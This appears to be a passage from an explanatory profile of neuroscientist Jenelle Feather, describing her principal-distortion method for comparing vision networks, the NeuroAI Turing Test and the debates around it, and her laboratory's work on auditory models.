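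The method begins with the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how easily an ideal observer could detect a small change to an image from a model's noisy responses. If a change ε shifts the responses by a lot compared with the noise, it is easy to detect. The model's sensitivity to the change is

d(ε) = √(εᵀFε)

where ε lists the change in each pixel and εᵀ is the same list written as a row. Most networks have no noise, so the team assumes a fixed amount of random noise in every unit. F then depends only on how fast each activation changes as each pixel changes.

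Take an image with two pixels. Model A has two units, one equal to twice the left pixel and the other equal to the right pixel. Model B has one unit equal to the left pixel and one equal to twice the right. With noise of variance 1 in each unit, their matrices are

F for A = diag(4, 1) and F for B = diag(1, 4)

where diag means that the numbers lie on the diagonal and the other entries are zero. If the left pixel changes by 1, then ε = (1, 0), and A's sensitivity is √4 = 2 while B's is √1 = 1. If the right pixel changes by 1, A's sensitivity is 1 and B's is 2.

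To compare the models, the team takes two changes, u and v, and calculates how much more sensitive each model is to u than to v. The distance between the models is

m = |ln(d_A(u) / d_A(v)) − ln(d_B(u) / d_B(v))|

If u changes only the left pixel and v changes only the right, the distance is |ln 2 − ln ½| = ln 4, or about 1.39. No other pair of changes gives a larger distance, because neither model is ever more than twice as sensitive as the other. Raising both pixels by 1 for u, and raising one and lowering the other by 1 for v, would be a poor choice, because both models have a sensitivity of √5 to each change and the distance is therefore zero.

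The best pair can also be used in an experiment. A viewer who can detect a change to the left pixel at half the size needed for the right pixel is like model A, and one with the opposite pattern is like model B. Only the ratio of the two sizes matters, so a model's overall sensitivity doesn't have to match the viewer's.

Some other methods could not distinguish these two models. Rescaling the units of A gives the units of B, so a linear regression without a penalty would predict any brain response equally well from either. Both models also preserve both pixel values, so both would pass a metamer test, as an identity mapping does.

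With more than two models, the team searches for the pair of changes that makes the log ratios, ln(d(u) / d(v)), vary most across the group. They call these changes principal distortions. Each round of tests with viewers needs only two, however many models there are. An earlier method by Berardino and colleagues found the most and least noticeable change for each model separately, so 32 models would require 64 changes. Principal distortions would require only ten changes if each round eliminated half the models.

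Feather and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet and ResNet50, a deeper image-recognition network. Across 100 photographs, AlexNet was more sensitive to changes in the textured or high-contrast parts of an image, while ResNet50 was more sensitive to changes in smooth areas such as a plain background. As far as the team knew, nobody had reported this difference before. The difference remained when they added versions of both networks trained on images with altered textures. When they added adversarially trained versions instead, the principal distortions separated the networks by training rather than architecture. Most stages of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most stages of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes in colour or to shading around edges.

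These results fit the metamer experiments, in which adversarial training helped but training on altered textures did not. They do not show that adversarially trained networks have more human-like sensitivities, because the team did not measure which changes people could detect and only inspected some examples by eye, for four simple models of early vision. The calculation is exact only for extremely small changes around one image, and two models that agree there may still classify very different images differently. The method also assumes a form of noise that generally differs from the variability of real neurons, and a different assumption could change which distortions it selects.

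## What she asks of a model of the brain, and her laboratory's work

Ranking models by how well they match the brain does not show how close the match needs to be. In February 2025, a few months before she moved to Carnegie Mellon, Feather proposed a standard with Meenakshi Khosla, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and Aran Nayebi, all equal authors. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* argues that a model should behave as people or animals do, and that its internal responses should differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differ from another's.

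The name refers to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. But different internal processes can produce the same behaviour, so the NeuroAI version also compares the internal processes.

### Two sets of distances

Researchers usually compare a model's score with the noise ceiling, the highest score that noise in the recordings allows. A second brain would normally fall short of this ceiling too, because individuals differ. Nayebi said in a podcast interview, *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (Middlebrooks, 2025), that when the same area of two brains is compared on the same stimulus, "there's just going to be variability between them". A model well below the noise ceiling may therefore already be as close to a brain as another brain is. Papers often report brain-to-brain scores only in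 a supplement, and Feather and colleagues want researchers to report them alongside the noise ceiling.

The test starts with the responses of several individuals and a model to the same stimuli. The researcher chooses a measure, M, of how far apart two sets of responses are. It could come from regression, representational geometry or people's answers in a behavioural experiment. M then gives two sets of distances:

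Δ_organism = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) : i ≠ j}

Δ_model = {M(X_m, Xᵢ)}

Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the responses of two individuals, and X_m is the model's. The first set contains the brain-to-brain distances and the second the model-to-brain distances, all corrected for noise.

The model must meet two conditions. First, a statistical test must fail to show that the model-to-brain and brain-to-brain distances come from different distributions. The test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distributions are the same, must be at least α, a threshold the researcher has chosen. Second, the means or medians must indicate that the model-to-brain distances are not systematically larger than the brain-to-brain distances.

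A model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour. If a model and a person give different answers to the same question, they must differ either in how they represent it or in how they get from the representation to the answer. A system with superhuman abilities would fail, because people could tell it apart from a human by those abilities. A model of a single brain area can be useful without matching behaviour, and Feather and colleagues treat such models as a step towards complete ones.

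### An illustration with three animals

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory has recordings from three monkeys, A, B and C, and a measure that gives the same distance in both directions. The brain-to-brain distances are 0.20 for A and B, 0.25 for A and C, and 0.30 for B and C. The model's distances from the three monkeys are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, so the model is much further from each monkey than the monkeys are from one another.

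The rank-sum test, one of those suggested in the paper, ranks all six distances and uses the ranks of the model's three. There are 20 ways to choose three ranks out of six, all equally likely if the distributions are the same. Here the model has the three highest ranks, one of the 20 possibilities. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, so p is 2/20, or 0.1, the lowest value any arrangement can give. At the usual threshold of 0.05, every model would therefore meet the first condition, even one that produced random numbers.

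Only the second condition rules this model out. The model's mean distance is 0.80, whereas the monkeys' is 0.25. A model with a mean of 0.28 would be harder to judge, because the definition does not specify how large a difference counts as systematic.

With four monkeys there would be six brain-to-brain distances and four model-to-brain distances, and p could fall to 2/210, or about 0.01. Some measures, such as regression, also give more scores for the same number of animals. One monkey's neurons may predict another's better than the reverse, so three monkeys give six brain-to-brain scores, and p can fall to 2/84, or about 0.02. But the rank-sum test assumes that the scores are independent, and these six all come from the same three brains.

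Even with many animals, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. A small or noisy experiment makes the first condition easier to meet. An equivalence test would avoid this problem. The researcher would set the largest acceptable difference in advance, and the model would pass only if the data ruled out anything larger.

### How close current models come

Feather and colleagues used scores from earlier studies to assess the field. In a classic dataset of macaque responses to pictures of objects, published by Majaj and colleagues in 2015, a network based on a standard design predicted responses in area IT almost as well as other monkeys' neurons did. Feather and colleagues conclude that researchers have "reasonably saturated" this dataset and should choose others. They also estimate that models of mouse visual cortex reach about 90% of the accuracy with which one animal's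 responses predict another's, and that models come close to that animal-to-animal level in the rodent medial entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation.

Models are far from passing other tests. In the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex, the best models predict neurons much less well than other animals' neurons do. Models are also worse than people at predicting how a physical scene will unfold. In hearing, Feather's earlier study with Tuckute found a clear gap between networks and listeners in representational geometry. The models' results in the metamer experiments count as failures on behaviour. All this evidence consists of comparisons between scores, which do not show that any model has met both formal conditions.

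The authors interpret results by comparing the brain-to-brain score with the models' scores and the noise ceiling. If no model reaches the brain-to-brain score, the models can still be improved. If models reach it and it is close to the noise ceiling, the dataset can no longer separate good models from better ones. If models reach it but it is well below the ceiling, and the data are good, then individuals really do differ, and the models probably resemble an average brain more than any particular one.

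### Whether the standard is too easy

Poor data can also lower the brain-to-brain score, which makes the test too lenient. Feather and colleagues accept this, and describe the measured similarity between brains as a lower bound on the true similarity. They propose checking how the score rises with more neurons, stimuli or repetitions, and collecting more data if it is still rising.

The NeuroAI Turing Test can set a low standard. *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain* (2025) uses it to compare networks with mice on six stimuli. The researchers compared the geometry of each animal's responses with that of the other animals' pooled neurons. The average correlation was 0.175, so a network needs only a weak resemblance to a mouse to reach that level.

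The most thorough response so far is *Only Brains Align with Brains*, by Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues in Germany (2026). They applied the brain-to-brain comparison to 47 networks and 19 visual regions, using fMRI recordings of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. The best networks matched or exceeded the brain-to-brain score in almost every region when they used regression, but not when they used representational geometry. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether the same networks seem to pass this comparison on the same data.

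Höfling and colleagues also question the comparison between pairs of people. One person's scan is noisy, so it predicts another's poorly. They suggest using the average of nine people's responses to predict the tenth person's. This gives a substantially higher target, which they think may also be more meaningful.

They propose a further test. Activity in one person's V1 resembles activity in some regions of another person's brain more than others, and this profile of resemblances is consistent across people. If a stage of a network is a good model of V1, it should have the same profile. No network matched people's profiles as closely as those profiles matched each other. V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained on video, had the highest overall scores but poor profiles for most regions. With regression, its networks predicted V1 and higher visual areas about equally well. That makes them useful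 for prediction, but a good model of V1 shouldn't contain the more complex features of later areas.

Other critics might call the NeuroAI Turing Test impossibly strict, since in several fields no model passes it. Feather and colleagues reply that models have already come close in some areas, and that researchers can use a persistent gap to decide where to work next. For the saturated areas they recommend more complex experiments, citing the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so a network and a brain that both solve it should be more alike. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which develops this idea mathematically, cites their test as a clear statement of NeuroAI's goal. The principle does not guarantee a match, however, and Höfling and colleagues point to evidence that recent gains in vision networks' abilities have not made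 them better models of the brain.

### The dispute over prediction

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues object to a more basic assumption, that a model's ability to predict brain activity is good evidence that it is similar to the brain. They argue that researchers should test models with controlled experiments that change one factor at a time, as psychologists do with people. In 2024 Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers argued that networks' predictions of activity in area IT depend disproportionately on the backgrounds of the images.

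Feather and colleagues answer that IT carries information about more than an object's category, so a good model should also predict IT's response to backgrounds. Judging whether a model relies too much on backgrounds would require knowing how much of that response different animals share. They add that their test also works with controlled experiments, because a researcher can use the results as the measure M and compare the model with the variation between people.

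This answers the criticism about backgrounds, but not a more general problem. A feature might predict a voxel as well as another listener's brain does, and so pass the test, only because the feature and the voxel are correlated in the test sounds. Exposing this would require testing with new sounds that break the correlation, which is the kind of experiment Bowers and his colleagues want. Feather and colleagues think such experiments cover too few situations to be the main evidence, because perception in natural settings depends on more factors than people can list in advance.

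They also discuss Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They reply that the test is not tied to any one measure, and that scores on existing measures have levelled off or fallen, which would be odd if researchers could easily inflate them. According to several studies, including Feather's with Canatar and Tuckute, the scores also do not simply reflect how many dimensions a network's activity occupies. Because researchers are free to choose the measure, however, they could choose one that is easy to pass. The authors recommend using several, and the strictest that suits the question.

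Bowers, Feather, Nayebi and five others took up the disagreement in public at a session they organised for the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) on 4 August 2026. The session was on whether NeuroAI has the right methods and theories for understanding the mind and brain, and CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2026) lists it as one of three new projects for debate. CCN's *All Posters* (2026) includes a poster by Bowers arguing that networks that score well on a benchmark of Gestalt perception, the grouping of parts into wholes, do not group parts as people do. Another, by Josh Wilson, reported that networks predict activity in the brain's object-recognition pathway as well as one animal's activity predicts another's. Both could be right, because a network can match the brain on one set of images and fail on images designed to test a particular ability.

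### Other ideas of what makes a model like a brain

Some researchers judge a model by its biological realism, such as whether its units fire in spikes as neurons do. Others look for a principle, such as energy efficiency. Feather and her colleagues value both but point out that neither establishes how close a model has to be to the brain. Spiking networks, for instance, often predict neural responses less well than ordinary ones. Feather and her colleagues want to find out which biological details matter for intelligent behaviour, rather than copy them all.

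Another objection is that an accurate model may be as hard to understand as the brain. The paper responds that a network is at least easier to study, since researchers can inspect every calculation in it. It briefly extends the argument to AI safety, where researchers try to explain networks' behaviour from their internal workings. The paper argues that such an explanation should hold across individual networks, since otherwise it may describe a quirk of one network. The impact statement also mentions privacy, consent to neural recording and the misuse of models that predict brain activity. Feather's university interview and professional profiles do not discuss AI risk or governance.

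### Choosing stimuli that separate models

Feather's own experiments often use synthetic stimuli, which can reveal differences that a set of photographs would miss. In 2025 she and William Broderick, a colleague at Flatiron, organised a symposium on such stimuli at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting. The society's programme, *Model-optimized stimuli* (2025), explains their value. Simple patterns such as stripes test clear hypotheses but may not reveal how vision works in natural scenes. Photographs are more natural, but many of their properties vary together, making it hard to tell which one a neuron responds to. A computer can use a model to design complex images that separate these properties.

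Broderick presented Plenoptic, free software that makes metamers and other synthetic images for any vision model that meets a few technical requirements. Binxu Wang reported that randomly chosen photographs often fail to drive neurons in higher visual areas through their full range of responses, but images designed with feedback from the neurons can. A model fitted only to photographs may therefore predict a neuron's responses poorly. In her own talk, Feather argued that people's responses to metamers, adversarial examples and other unusual stimuli can distinguish models even when the usual brain-based benchmarks do not. This gives the behavioural half of the NeuroAI Turing Test a practical use.

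Feather's Bluesky feed also included announcements for Data on the Brain & Mind, a workshop on new datasets at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The feed mixes her own posts with other people's, so it is unclear from these announcements whether she was an organiser.

### The Laboratory for Computational Perception

At Carnegie Mellon, Feather has begun to apply model metamers to the recognition of everyday sounds. She said in her 2026 interview with the university that a student in her laboratory wants to know how the brain gets from a sound's acoustic properties to its meaning, for example from a pattern of frequencies to knowing that a dog is barking. She described this as current work and gave no results.

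She called much of the laboratory's research "stress testing", meaning a search for where models and biology differ. The group runs some experiments in which people identify sounds or images, but it does much of its research with other laboratories.

One such collaboration, led from Georgia Tech, studied how auditory cortex is laid out. Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues, including Murty and Feather (listed at Carnegie Mellon), reported the work in *End-to-end topographic auditory models replicate signatures of human auditory cortex* (2025). Neurons with similar responses lie close together in auditory cortex, forming smooth maps of frequency in its early areas and clusters that respond most strongly to speech or music further on. The team built networks whose units also have positions, and found that the networks reproduced features of this layout. Neither regression nor representational similarity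 analysis takes a unit's position into account, so a network could do well on either without such a map.

Feather hopes that models of hearing will eventually help people with hearing loss. In the approach she described, researchers would start with an accurate model of a healthy auditory system and simulate a particular kind of damage to the ear. They would then look for a way of processing sound that brought the damaged model's responses closer to the healthy model's, and use it in a hearing aid or a cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve electrically. Nobody has yet tested a device designed by her laboratory in this way.

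The plan depends on the model being right about which differences between sounds matter to a listener. If the model discarded a difference that the listener needed, its results could show a hearing aid's output as equivalent to healthy hearing when the person could not understand it. A model of the average listener may also not be enough. Writing about brain-computer interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a machine, Feather and colleagues say that matching the individual may ultimately matter more than matching the population. They see a reliable match to the population as the first step.
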